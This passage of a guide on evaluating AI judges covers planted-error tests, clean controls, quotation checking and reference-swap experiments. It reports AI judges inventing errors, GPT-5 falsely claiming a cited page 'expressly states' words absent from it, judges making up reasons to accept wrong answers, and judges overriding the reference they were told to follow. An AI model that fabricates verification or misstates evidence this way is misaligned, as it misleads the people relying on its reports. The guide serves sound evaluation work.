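| Three frontier models on *Nature*-family papers | Scientists | A criticism that is wrong or unclear | 14% to 18% of criticisms |
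| ICLR reviewers | Gemini 3.0 Flash | A clear false statement about the paper | 0.32 per review |
| AI models on ICLR papers | Gemini 3.0 Flash | A clear false statement about the paper | 0.03 to 0.17 per review |

For someone who runs a judge today, the third row is probably the best starting point, since it rests on expert labels of fairly recent models, but newer models have replaced all three. Kim and colleagues tested some of these newer models on a benchmark that uses a model instead of the scientists to rate criticisms. That model rated 93.8% of GPT-5.4's criticisms as correct, significant and well supported, but only 71.5% of Claude Opus 4.7's.

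These newer figures should be treated with great caution. GPT-5.2's score among them is 88.9%, but the scientists had scored it at 60.0% on the same benchmark. Yet the best of the models that Kim and colleagues tested as labellers agreed with individual scientists about as often as the scientists agreed with each other. A labeller can evidently agree well with scientists on individual claims and still give a badly inflated total, because its mistakes mostly go in one direction.

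A team that can't afford expert labels for everything can correct for this. It has experts label a few hundred claims and uses them to measure the labelling model's sensitivity, which is the share of false claims it flags, and its specificity, the share of true claims it passes. The Rogan–Gladen correction then estimates the true share of false claims:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

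If the model flags 14% of claims, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, the corrected estimate is (0.14 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 12%. Kim and colleagues used this correction when a model counted how often reviewers made the same criticism. The correction works only if the expert-labelled claims resemble the rest, and it adjusts the total without showing which labels are wrong.

### How many claims to label

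Suppose experts label 200 independent claims and find 170 true, a precision of 85%. The standard error is the square root of 0.85 × 0.15 / 200, or about 2.5 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 80% to 90%. To narrow it to two points each way, the experts would need to label about 1,200 claims.

Claims from one critique are not independent. If a judge misreads metres as feet at the start of a critique, it may go on to make three false claims: that the result is wrong, that the conclusion doesn't follow and that the graph has the wrong scale. Some responses are also harder to judge than others, so false claims tend to cluster in a few critiques. As a result, 200 claims from 20 critiques hold less information than 200 claims from 200 critiques.

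A common formula estimates that the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of claims per critique and r is the correlation between claims in the same critique. For ten claims per critique and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8. The 200 claims then give about as much information as 71 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 77% to 93%.

The correlation of 0.2 is made up, but the effect also appears in real data. Kim and colleagues had 442 ratings of GPT-5.2's criticisms. If these had been independent, the interval around 86.2% would have run from about 83% to 89%. Kim and colleagues instead resampled whole papers with replacement and recalculated the average 10,000 times, which gave an interval from 80.7% to 91.2%. Some of the extra width comes from counting each paper equally, no matter how many criticisms it had.

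The same method works for judges. It resamples whole critiques, or whole responses if the judge critiqued each response several times. For a fixed budget, labelling a few claims from each of many critiques is usually better than labelling every claim in a few critiques. The claims should then be picked at random, because labellers who choose for themselves may pick the ones that look suspicious.

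### Planted errors and clean controls

Expert labelling is slow mainly because nobody knows in advance what is wrong with a response. A tester can avoid this by putting the errors there:

1. Collect responses and have experts, or a program where possible, confirm that they are correct.
2. Copy some of them, put one mistake into each copy, and record where it is and why it is wrong.
3. Give the judge the altered and the unaltered responses in random order, one per call, without revealing how many contain errors.
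4. For the altered responses, count the critiques that name the planted error.
5. For the unaltered ones, the clean controls, count the critiques that report any error. If the control really is clean, every such error is invented.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known use of planted errors, CriticGPT. OpenAI trained this version of GPT-4 on human ratings to find bugs in code written by ChatGPT. OpenAI wanted to help the people who rate ChatGPT's answers for training, since raters often miss bugs.

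To get code with known bugs, McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to add subtle bugs to code written by ChatGPT. The contractors described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. They could also run an existing critic on the altered code, and were told to check that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. This requirement made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

The contractors then compared several critiques of the same code without knowing who or what had written them. They rated each critique from 1 to 7 on four attributes:

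- whether it covered all the clear and severe problems
- whether it caught the particular bug that someone had planted or found earlier
- whether it contained hallucinated bugs or nitpicks
- how helpful it was overall.

The description of the bug made this task easier, and raters who had it agreed with each other more than those who did not. A critic trained only on unaltered code did much worse, and McAleese and colleagues suspect less consistent ratings were the reason.

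The evaluation used two sets of code, one with planted bugs and one with natural bugs that a human rater had already caught. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught far more of the planted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code on their own, even though the contractors spent about 50 minutes on a typical example. On the natural bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

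The models also invented more problems than the contractors did. Contractors working alone reported the fewest hallucinated bugs and nitpicks, followed by contractors working with CriticGPT, CriticGPT alone, and ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues describe CriticGPT's rate as still "quite high". Contractors working with CriticGPT started from its critique and could edit it. They often deleted comments and less often added their own. These teams caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, with fewer spurious complaints.

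A rate of invented errors is hard to extract from this ranking because raters scored hallucinated bugs together with nitpicks, which can be true. If CriticGPT had replaced every hallucination with a trivial but accurate remark about variable names, its score on this attribute might not have changed much.

### Trading real bugs against spurious ones

CriticGPT's critiques caught more bugs when they contained more comments, but they also made more spurious claims. This would be expected if the judge is unsure about many of its complaints, since each extra comment could be right or wrong. CriticGPT uses a search method called Force Sampling Beam Search to control the trade-off.

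Each comment in a CriticGPT critique starts with a quotation from the code. The search forces the model to begin a quotation, so that it has to comment on something, and samples four ways to continue. A reward model, which predicts how human raters would rank critiques, scores the four, and the search keeps the best two. It then forces each of these to begin another quotation, and repeats the process until it has done four rounds. This produces 28 candidate critiques. The search picks the one with the highest value of:

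reward score + length modifier × number of quotations

In a hypothetical example, one candidate critique has two comments and a reward score of 1.0, and another has five comments and a score of 0.4. With a length modifier of 0.1, the short critique ranks higher, with a total of 1.2 against 0.9. With a modifier of 0.3, the long one ranks higher, with 1.9 against 1.6. An operator can choose between short, cautious critiques and long, thorough ones without retraining the model. The standard setting gave about four comments per critique.

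The search gave better combinations of thoroughness and accuracy, but it couldn't remove the trade-off. McAleese and colleagues also didn't know which setting was best for training ChatGPT, because finding out would have required a separate training run for each. The best setting surely depends on the use. Ten false alarms may be acceptable in a security review if the critic also finds one serious bug, but they would ruin the data for a team that counts complaints to decide what its model is bad at.

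### When the controls are missing or dirty

Both of CriticGPT's evaluation sets consisted of code with known bugs, so the results don't show how often it would report a bug in correct code. In the puzzle experiments, GPT-4 invented the most errors when the answer it was critiquing was correct.

McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a human had rated "flawless". Where it reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When second raters worked without critiques, they gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The critiques may have persuaded some reviewers too easily. But the result also means that one person's approval doesn't guarantee that an answer is free of errors. If such an answer is used as a control,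 a judge that reports a real mistake in it could be wrongly counted as inventing one.

Jiang and colleagues had found a version of this problem the year before. They gave their judge the reference answers from seven kinds of task, which ought to be free of errors. The larger version of the judge deducted nothing from 49% of them on average. The figure was 95% for long answers to questions, but only 21% for translations and 25% for mathematics. Most of the deductions for translations were small, and some may have been fair, since a reference translation can have a clumsy word. The mathematics results look worse, because whenever the judge faulted a reference solution it took off more than a point, which is hard to explain as a matter of taste.

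The most reliable controls come from tasks where a program can confirm the answer, such as puzzles, code with thorough tests or machine-checked proofs. For essays and research papers, testers probably can't do better than having several experts check each control and recheck it whenever a judge reports an error.

Even with good controls, a test needs many of them. If a judge invents no errors on n controls, the upper end of the 95% interval for its true false-alarm rate is about 3/n. With 50 controls, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%.

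Many tests have no controls at all. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, ten in each, and ran them through AI models and two commercial review tools. Some of the errors were altered statements, and others were deletions of something important, such as the sentence that explains how the study calculated its main measure. Another model decided which findings matched the planted errors. These are some of the results:

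| System | Planted errors caught | All findings | Findings per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 | 10.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59 | 310 | 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, with thinking | 52 | 227 | 4.4 |
| Reviewer3, a commercial tool | 30 | 125 | 4.2 |

Litvak acknowledges that the test did not measure false positives. The top system caught 71 errors with 512 findings. If each caught error accounts for one finding, 441 findings are left over. Nobody knows how many of those are real flaws in the original papers, and the score of 71 would be the same whatever the number. If 90% are real, the system invented about four errors per paper and would be a superb reviewer. At 40%, it invented about 26 per paper, and an author would waste days on them.

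This omission also affects the ranking. A system that lists every complaint it can think of will tend to catch more planted errors, and a test like this doesn't penalize it for the rest. Litvak notes that the more successful systems generally reported more issues. Together, all the systems caught 93 planted errors, more than any one of them alone, but the 11 systems on the leaderboard reported 3,641 findings in total, many of them presumably duplicates. Whether the pooled findings are useful depends on how many of them are true.

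The ratio in the last column doesn't measure precision. A low ratio could come from a system that rarely invents errors, or from one that overlooks most of the papers' original flaws. Running the unaltered papers through the same systems would show which findings have nothing to do with the planted errors, though experts would still have to decide whether those findings are true. Labelling 20 random findings per system would have been a quick way to start.

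### How far to trust a single flag

A test with both planted errors and clean controls measures how often the judge flags flawed responses and how often it flags correct ones. The probability that a given flag is right depends on both rates and on the share of responses that are flawed.

Take a judge that flags 80% of flawed responses and 10% of correct ones, and give it 1,000 responses:

| | Half are flawed | A tenth are flawed |
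|---|---|---|
| Flawed responses | 500 | 100 |
| Flawed responses flagged | 400 | 80 |
| Correct responses flagged | 50 | 90 |
| Share of flags on flawed responses | 400 of 450, or 89% | 80 of 170, or 47% |

The judge is the same in both columns. In general, if a share p of responses is flawed, and the judge flags a share S of flawed responses and a share F of correct ones, then:

share of flags that are right = p × S / (p × S + (1 − p) × F)

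Testers often make half of their responses flawed, because this gives a good estimate of both rates for a given number of responses. But the share of flags that are correct will be far higher in such a test than when the judge grades a strong model. As the model under evaluation improves, fewer of its responses are flawed, so a larger share of the judge's flags will be false even if the judge hasn't changed. A team that read the critiques carefully a year ago and found them reliable may need to check them again.

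To use the formula, a team needs to estimate p for its own responses, which it can do by having experts grade a random sample without the judge's help. The two rates may also shift, since a strong model's mistakes are probably subtler than planted ones, so the judge will catch fewer of them.

These figures still overstate how often the judge is right, because they count a flag as right whenever the response is flawed, even if the critique names the wrong error. Suppose that happens in a quarter of the flags on flawed responses. Then only 60 of the 170 flags in the second column, or 35%, point to a real mistake. Naming the wrong error matters little when the judge is used only to filter out bad responses, since the flawed response is removed anyway. But someone who uses the critiques to fix the responses would be trying to correct an invented error about two times in three.

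## Checking the judge's quotations against the text

A program can check the quotations in every critique, including those that experts can't get to. The judge has to quote the passage behind each complaint, and the program searches the response for those words. If they aren't there, the judge has misquoted the response and the complaint needs review. The search takes almost no compute and doesn't need a second model. CriticGPT's comments would suit this check, since each starts with a quotation from the code.

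### Getting quotations that a program can check

A judge that writes free prose will quote some passages and paraphrase others, and a program can't reliably tell which is which. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter format to have models mark errors in translations and in texts such as weather reports. The model returns a list of errors, each with three fields: the reason for the complaint, the exact text of the faulty passage, and the type of error. The model writes the reason before it picks the passage.

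In a small test of prompts, the detailed guidelines mattered more than the reasons. For Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta, removing the guidelines lowered the F1 score for overlap with the researchers' own markings from 0.20 to 0.11, while removing the reasons hardly changed it. The reasons are still useful because they contain the claims that someone will later want to check.

A judge's output should also name the document that each quotation comes from. INSTRUCTSCORE marked down a translation for a phrase that was only in the reference. A program that searched the whole prompt would have found the phrase and accepted the complaint. A judge that compares two responses should name the source too, since it may criticize one response for words that are only in the other.

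The judge's prompt must also contain the full text being quoted. For *GRACE*, a dataset of questions about Canadian law, Xu, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to answer with quotations from a statute. A program could trace 80.2% of the model's quotations to the statute when it was in the prompt. The model kept quoting when the statute was left out, but the program could trace only 16.8% of those quotations. A judge may well also produce quotations that can't be traced to the text if its software cuts off the end of a long response without warning.

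### Matching in tiers

Searching for a quotation as an unbroken string of characters misses many honest quotations. Xu and colleagues noticed that the model writing their answers often joined the opening words of a legal provision to the one sub-paragraph that applied, skipping the text in between. Lawyers routinely quote this way, but a plain search would flag the result as a fabrication. Xu and colleagues therefore sorted quotations into six tiers.

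The examples below are made up. They assume the response contains this sentence, with "air pressure" in bold: "On a mountain the air pressure is lower, so water boils at a lower temperature."

| Tier | What counts | Example of a quotation |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Every character matches, including formatting symbols | the \*\*air pressure\*\* is lower |
| Normalised | It matches after the program removes extra spaces and the symbols for bold and italics | the air pressure is lower |
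| Cleaned | It matches after the program also removes quotation marks, section notes and final punctuation | the air pressure is lower. |
| Assembled | It consists of separate fragments, and each one occurs in the text | On a mountain … water boils at a lower temperature |
| Partial | At least half of the fragments occur in the text | On a mountain … water boils more slowly |
| Unsupported | None of the above | air pressure rises with height |

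The program tries the tiers in order from the top and records the first that fits. Xu and colleagues discarded any question with a quotation in the last two tiers. For a judge, keeping the critique and sending the complaints with such quotations to a person makes more sense, since a garbled quotation can still point to a real mistake.

A quotation in the assembled tier can be badly misleading even when all its fragments occur in the response in the right order. If a response says, "The drug is safe for adults. It is not safe for infants," a judge could quote it as "The drug is … not safe". Requiring fragments of at least five or six words prevents most such splices, and a person can read the rest. Very short quotations cause a similar problem, because a single number or a word like "therefore" will match almost anywhere.

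### How much the tiers matter

*TenetBench* (Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models help people break their own profession's code of ethics. A typical request might come from a notary or an auditor, and fulfilling it would breach a particular clause of a Russian professional code. A judge built on the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B reads the clause, the request and the response. If it finds a breach, it must quote the offending words where possible.

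The judge found 1,343 breaches of clauses that prohibit something, and it cited a fragment of the response for each. The search gave these results:

| Result of the search | Fragments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Found word for word | about 837 | 62.3% |
| Found once the program ignores formatting | 288 | 21.4% |
| Found in part, because the judge had shortened or reordered the text | 133 | 9.9% |
| Absent from the response | 85 | 6.3% |

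A plain search would have flagged 506 of the 1,343 fragments, or 38%, as fabricated. Only 85 of those 506 were absent from the response, so five out of six alarms would have been false. Most of the false alarms arose because the judge's quotations left out the responses' markdown, the symbols that chatbots use for bold text and headings.

Anichkov and colleagues decided in advance that 95% of the fragments should be traceable. The judge fell short both under their declared rule, which accepted only word-for-word matches (62.3%), and under the most generous reading (93.7%). Anyone who reports such a figure should say which tiers count as a match, because that choice moved the same judge's result by 31 points.

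In the 85 cases where the quoted fragment is absent from the text, a reader can't confirm the verdict from the evidence cited. The verdict may still be correct, as the judge could have paraphrased a real breach. In a separate validation, its verdicts on whether a response broke the clause agreed closely with those of human specialists.

### When the quotation is real but doesn't support the charge

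In the boiling-water example, the judge claimed that, according to the response, air pressure rises with height. If the judge had been required to quote the response, it could have cited "On a mountain the air pressure is lower". The program would find those words and accept the complaint, even though the quotation contradicts it. As Xu and colleagues point out, string matching shows that a quotation is real but not that the reasoning based on it is sound.

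More often, a quotation is relevant but supports only part of the claim. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, had 14 models use medical guidelines to answer 222 clinical questions and support every claim with an exact quotation. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 attached at least one genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims. A second model, given only the question, the claim and its quotations, rated 37.1% of the claims as fully supported and nearly all the others as partly supported.

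Most of those claims had better support available. Zhang and colleagues searched the guideline sections that Claude Opus 5 had read and found quotations that raised the share of fully supported claims to 85.1%. The claims came from clinical answers, but the same probably applies to critiques. If a judge quotes "the distance is 40" and objects that the response forgot to convert miles to kilometres, the quotation isn't enough to show whether the objection is right, because the conversion may be on the line above. It helps to ask the judge to quote the whole step or sentence, and to treat a charge with incomplete evidence as unproven rather than false.

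A judge can also collect its evidence accurately and then disregard it, which a quotation check could miss. In an experiment in *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), judges had to list the evidence for and against a claim before ruling on it. When a judge gave a one-sided verdict on mixed evidence, its own list usually included the evidence against that verdict. This was less common for two open-weight judges (27 of 58 cases and 13 of 37).

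### Fabricated verification

The most detailed evidence on whether models check a text before endorsing it comes from law. American lawyers support a legal rule by citing a case, and often the exact page. Software can easily check whether the case exists. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tested whether models detect when a real case does not support the statement that cites it.

The model receives a paragraph with one citation marked, along with the text of the cited source. If the citation names a page, it receives only that page. It then answers yes or no to whether the source supports the statement, and gives a reason. To create citations that deserve a "no", Verma altered real ones at three levels of difficulty:

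- **Easy.** The new citation is to a case from an unrelated document.
- **Medium.** The new citation is to another case that the same document cites earlier, so the general subject is similar.
- **Hard.** The case stays the same and only the page number changes. An example is a citation of page 112 where the original had page 105.

The citations came from a collection of court opinions and a collection of legal briefs. The briefs lacked the earlier paragraphs needed for the medium level. Three legal analysts labelled a small sample without seeing the expected answers. Their labels matched those answers 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs. Some altered citations may therefore still be valid by chance, which would make the models look slightly worse than they are.

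The table shows six of the 14 model configurations that Verma tested. Recall is the share of altered citations that the model flagged, and the false-positive rate is the share of valid citations that it flagged.

| Model | Opinions: easy recall | Opinions: medium recall | Opinions: hard recall | Opinions: false positives | Briefs: hard recall | Briefs: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
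| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 91.6% | 60.6% | 34.9% | 79.6% | 50.8% |
| GPT-5 | 99.6% | 87.5% | 55.5% | 11.6% | 77.0% | 14.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.6% | 90.2% | 48.5% | 15.6% | 64.0% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 99.8% | 90.3% | 59.8% | 13.1% | 82.0% | 14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2% | 81.2% | 36.5% | 4.1% | 54.0% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 88.5% | 56.3% | 11.0% | 82.7% | 11.9% |

Every model caught nearly all the unrelated cases. Recall on wrong pages in court opinions ranged from 36.5% to 60.6%. GPT-4o had the highest recall, but much of that came from flagging so many citations, including about a third of the valid ones. Models did better on briefs. Verma suggests, without testing it, that briefs may make narrower statements, which would make a wrong page stand out more.

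Most worryingly, in about two-thirds of the wrong-page citations it accepted, GPT-5 asserted that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something that was not there. Verma calls this fabricated verification. The model makes a false claim about the page and, in effect, also falsely claims to have checked it.

In one case, a court had quoted an earlier opinion as saying that statements "must be analyzed in context". The quotation is on page 364 of that opinion, but Verma changed the citation to page 371, which describes competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and quoted the case as explicitly requiring that a misrepresentation be judged "within the context in which it was communicated". Nothing like those words appears on page 371, the only page GPT-5 had.

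GPT-5 may have remembered the opinion from its training, or made up a plausible sentence from the paragraph that cited it. The study can't show which. Either way, a lawyer who read only GPT-5's explanation would have no reason to doubt the quotation, but a program that searched page 371 for the quoted words would have rejected it at once.

Verma also looked at the wrong-page citations that GPT-5 accepted where the source paragraph quoted the cited case word for word. In 92% of these, the quoted words did not appear on the page GPT-5 had received, so searching for the quotation could have caught most of the misses in this group without any legal judgement. In the other 8%, the words did appear on that page, so GPT-5 may have been right to accept some of those citations.

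### What a stricter prompt gained and cost

Verma then wrote a "page-grounded" prompt that told the model to confirm that any quoted words appear on the page and that the page supports the exact statement, rather than just covering the same topic. The prompt also told the model not to write "expressly states" unless the words or a close paraphrase are there, and it included an example of a page from the right case that didn't support the statement.

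Recall on wrong pages rose for every model, by 9.7 to 27.8 percentage points on opinions and by 6.5 to 35.5 points on briefs. False positives also rose for every model, by 1.0 to 24.7 points. Verma concludes that the prompt made the models more sceptical overall, not more selective.

The last two columns use the formula from the previous section to show what this means for someone reading the flags. They assume that one citation in ten has the wrong page and the rest are valid.

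| Model, on court opinions | Hard recall, before and after | False positives, before and after | Flags that are right, before | Flags that are right, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.5% → 68.8% | 11.6% → 16.9% | 35% | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 59.8% → 73.2% | 13.1% → 19.5% | 34% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2% → 77.9% | 11.9% → 36.4% | 36% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% → 51.5% | 4.1% → 5.1% | 50% | 53% |

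With the new prompt, most models caught more wrong pages, but each flag was slightly less likely to be correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash's flags became much less reliable. Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, caught many more wrong pages with almost no extra false alarms, though it still missed nearly half of all wrong pages.

Extra reasoning offered a better trade-off than the prompt. It raised GPT-5.4's recall on opinions from 48.5% to 59.8% and slightly lowered its false positives. All of these models have successors, which may do better. But a program can search for the quoted words first and pass the result to the judge, so there is little reason to leave that search to a model.

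### Checking an alleged omission

Many complaints are about something missing, such as "The response never gives a maximum dose", so the judge has no passage to quote. In some settings, these make up a large share of complaints. In TenetBench, 130 of the 279 requests used to compare models involved a duty to do something, which a response can breach by leaving something out. The traceability figures cover only prohibitions.

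Judges are also poor at noticing what is absent. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) removed, changed or added a fact in a copy of each of a set of medical notes, then measured how often a judge scored the altered copy below the original. Guessing would achieve 50%. Across eight judge designs, the figure was 79% to 94% for added or changed facts and only 50% to 63% for removed ones. Different wording and repeated votes did not fix this.

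Replacing the open question "Is anything missing?" with a series of closed ones helped. One method listed the facts from the doctor's conversation with the patient, then checked the note for each. It found only 24.6% of the notes with omissions but wrongly flagged just 2.7% of the complete notes. A single prompt that followed the same steps found 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones.

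Those methods were built to find omissions that nobody had reported. Checking an omission that a judge has alleged is easier, because the critique already names the missing content. It is also possible to refute the charge with a quotation, since one passage that contains the content proves the judge wrong. The check can go like this:

1. Confirm that the response is complete and that the judge received all of it.
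2. Turn the charge into a statement about the response that would be true if the charge were false, such as "The response gives a maximum dose."
3. Search the whole response for words, numbers and units that such a passage would probably contain.
4. If the search doesn't settle it, ask a person or another model whether the response contains the content. Ask about one alleged omission at a time, and require a quotation with any "yes".
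5. Search for that quotation using the tiers. If it is there and supplies the content, the charge is false.

In a made-up case, a judge claims that a response about a painkiller leaves out the maximum dose. Under the heading "Safety", the response says, "Do not take more than eight tablets in 24 hours." A search for "maximum" or "dose" finds nothing, but a search for "tablets" finds the sentence and shows that the judge's claim is false.

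The first step, which is easy to forget, is to check whether the judged response is complete. In TenetBench, 126 of 9,450 verdicts were on responses that broke off before the end. The judge was instructed to answer "unclear" instead of asserting that something was absent from an unfinished response, but it asserted an absence in 123 of the 126 verdicts.

Searching the whole response matters because writers repeat themselves. In the notes that Fox and colleagues studied, 32.0% of the facts appeared in more than one place, and a second mention was usually under a different heading. When they tried to remove every trace of a fact from a note, 55 of 126 attempts failed their checks, mostly because the fact was still there or the note no longer read naturally. A judge that checks only where a fact would normally appear can easily report it as missing when it is elsewhere in the response.

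*Autorubric*, an open-source grading tool (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), has a useful format for the fourth step. The judge considers one criterion per call and answers "met", "unmet" or "cannot assess", with a short reason that cites evidence. "Cannot assess" gives the checker an alternative to guessing. An "unmet" verdict is often a claim that the text omits something, so the same check can be run on the tool's own output.

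If neither the search nor the checker finds the content, the omission is probably real, though both may have missed an unusual paraphrase. The judge should then quote the words of the task or the rubric that require the content, so the program can search for those too.

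## Checking whether the judge follows the reference answer

FreshQA is a set of questions whose answers can change over time, such as when the New England Patriots last played the Miami Dolphins. *DAFE* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2025) describes a judge that received this question, a response with the date 1 January 2023, and the reference answer, 24 November 2024, which is almost two years later. The judge accepted the response and explained that its date "matches the information provided".

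This is a false claim about the reference. The quotation check in the previous section could miss it because the judge quoted nothing from the reference, and the date it repeated appears in the response.

A judge can misstate a reference in its own prompt because no separate step compares the reference with the response, and the prompt may conflict with what the judge learned in training. Here the judge may have relied on training data that covered the January game but probably ended before the November one. Once it had accepted the response, it had to justify the verdict, and the usual justification is that the response matches the reference. Badshah and Sajjad noticed that judges tended to accept wrong responses to time-sensitive questions and make up reasons for doing so.

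A judge that relies on its memory can also reject a correct response. Another question was which German foreign minister signed the Treaty of Versailles. Both the reference and the response named Hermann Müller, so the judge only had to compare two identical names. But Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, marked the response false on the grounds that Müller was the chancellor and Gustav Stresemann was the foreign minister who signed. In fact, Müller was foreign minister in 1919 and became chancellor later, and Stresemann became foreign minister only in 1923.

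### The swapped-reference test

*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges follow the reference or their own memory by changing the reference and checking whether the verdicts changed with it. Thirteen judges were tested on about 1,000 questions from each of NQ-Open (questions that people typed into Google), PopQA (questions about people and things of varying fame) and SciQ (science questions), and on 452 questions from FreshQA.

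For each question, they replaced the original answer with a wrong one in two ways:

- **Random swap.** The new reference is another answer of the same type from the same dataset. For the question of how many University of California campuses there are, 10 became 126.
- **Plausible swap.** GPT-5 wrote a wrong answer that sounds reasonable. For a question about what makes up Iceland, "volcanoes" became "glaciers". The researchers kept only swaps that all thirteen judges considered wrong.

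GPT-4o then wrote one response with the original answer and one with the swapped answer. Each judge graded each response against each reference. The prompt was the grading template from OpenAI's SimpleQA benchmark, which many teams use. A judge that follows the reference should accept any response that matches the reference in the prompt, even if that reference is false.

The table shows how often four of the judges gave the right verdict on NQ-Open with random swaps. "Small Qwen" is Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a reasoning model.

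| Reference | Response | Right verdict | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | Small Qwen | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | Correct | 94.5% | 99.4% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Original | Swapped | Incorrect | 98.5% | 95.7% | 96.4% | 97.1% |
| Swapped | Original | Incorrect | 91.7% | 74.1% | 70.7% | 92.6% |
| Swapped | Swapped | Correct | 26.8% | 54.3% | 96.2% | 98.7% |

Lee and colleagues average the two pairings for each reference and subtract:

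gap = accuracy with original references − accuracy with swapped references

For GPT-4o, accuracy was (94.5 + 98.5) / 2 = 96.5% with the original references and (91.7 + 26.8) / 2 = 59.3% with the swapped ones, a gap of about 37 points. The gap was 33.4 points for Llama 3.3 70B, 14.6 for the small Qwen model and 2.8 for GPT-5.

The four pairings are more informative than the gap alone. When the reference changed, GPT-4o rarely accepted the original answer, so it wasn't simply grading from memory. It seems to have required a response to both match the reference and be true. No response can meet both requirements when the reference is false, so GPT-4o rejected almost everything.

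The small Qwen model acted more as if a response could match either the swapped reference or the original answer. It accepted nearly all responses that matched the swapped reference, but also 29.3% of those that gave the original answer. On the science questions, it accepted the original answer 76% of the time, and its gap grew to 40 points.

### True claims and a wrong verdict

One test question was about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. The swap changed the reference answer from Shere Khan to Bing Russell, and the response named Bing Russell. GPT-4o, prompted to reason step by step, wrote that "the reference entity is incorrect" and that the response repeated it. It concluded that "the correct answer should be Shere Khan" and marked the response incorrect.

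GPT-4o's statements about the book are true, so an auditor who checked them against the facts would find no error. The verdict is still wrong under the rules of the test, because the judge was supposed to treat the reference as correct. At least this critique shows that the judge overrode the reference. The football critique is harder to catch, because in it the judge claims that the answer matches the reference when it doesn't.

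Lee and colleagues read 50 of GPT-4o's explanations from cases where it gave the right verdict under the standard prompt but the wrong one when it reasoned step by step. In all 50, it openly overrode the reference answer. Because the cases were selected this way, they don't show how often GPT-4o does this.

### When judges override the reference

The clearest evidence that memory causes these errors comes from another kind of swap. Lee and colleagues had each judge answer the questions itself and, where its answer differed from the original reference, used that answer as the new reference. The gap almost disappeared, so the judges could evidently follow a changed reference if they agreed with it.

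The gap was usually larger when the new reference conflicted more strongly with what the judge had learned in training. On NQ-Open, GPT-4o's gap was 37 points with random swaps but 13 with plausible ones. Swapping in a famous name, such as Dwayne Johnson as the star of *The Elephant Man*, widened the gap more than swapping in an obscure one. The science questions, whose answers rarely change, produced some of the largest gaps, including 59.8 points for Llama 3.3 70B. Gaps were smaller for facts that change quickly, perhaps because the judges had lower confidence in them.

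Larger models were not consistently better. Qwen2.5-32B, for instance, had a larger gap on NQ-Open than Qwen2.5-7B.

Lee and colleagues also tried to fix the problem with prompts, using GPT-4o. The table shows the gap in points, so lower is better.

| Prompt | NQ-Open, random | NQ-Open, plausible | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 37.3 | 13.0 | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| Told to rely only on the reference | 22.5 | 11.2 | 34.1 | 20.2 |
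| Given examples with swapped references | 33.3 | 15.6 | 49.2 | 26.6 |
| Told to reason step by step | 40.3 | 8.1 | 66.2 | 17.8 |
| Step by step, with a majority vote | 42.7 | 7.1 | 65.4 | 11.8 |

Telling the judge directly to rely only on the reference helped in every column, but the random-swap gaps stayed above 20 points. The instruction is easy to add, so it's worth including. Examples didn't reliably help.

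Step-by-step reasoning reduced the gap for plausible swaps but increased it for random swaps on three of the four datasets. The increase may be due to what GPT-4o did in the Mowgli explanation, where it wrote down the answer it remembered as it reasoned and then graded the response against that answer. An absurd reference makes this more likely because it is easier to recognize as wrong. A majority vote didn't close these gaps.

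However, models trained to reason did much better than models without that training. On the science questions with random swaps, the ordinary version of Qwen3-30B had a gap of 49.3 points, compared with 13.8 for the reasoning version. The study doesn't explain why trained reasoning helped when prompted reasoning often hurt.

### Whether newer judges have the same problem

GPT-5's gap never exceeded 2.8 points on any dataset with either kind of swap, so the paper's general warning about judges seems too broad, at least for the strongest models. GPT-5 now has several successors.

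Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, argue instead that newer models may be even more exposed. They first had GPT-4o grade 50 answers against references. Its chance-corrected agreement with human graders was 0.79, compared with 0.90 between the humans.

In one of the disagreements, the question was whether you can treat a toothache at home, and the reference was "Yes." The response also said yes, but it repeated dangerous advice from a passage the responding model had been told to use, such as putting motor oil on the tooth. GPT-4o marked the response incorrect, partly because the advice "contradicts the correct answer". The reference doesn't mention any treatment, so the advice can't contradict it.

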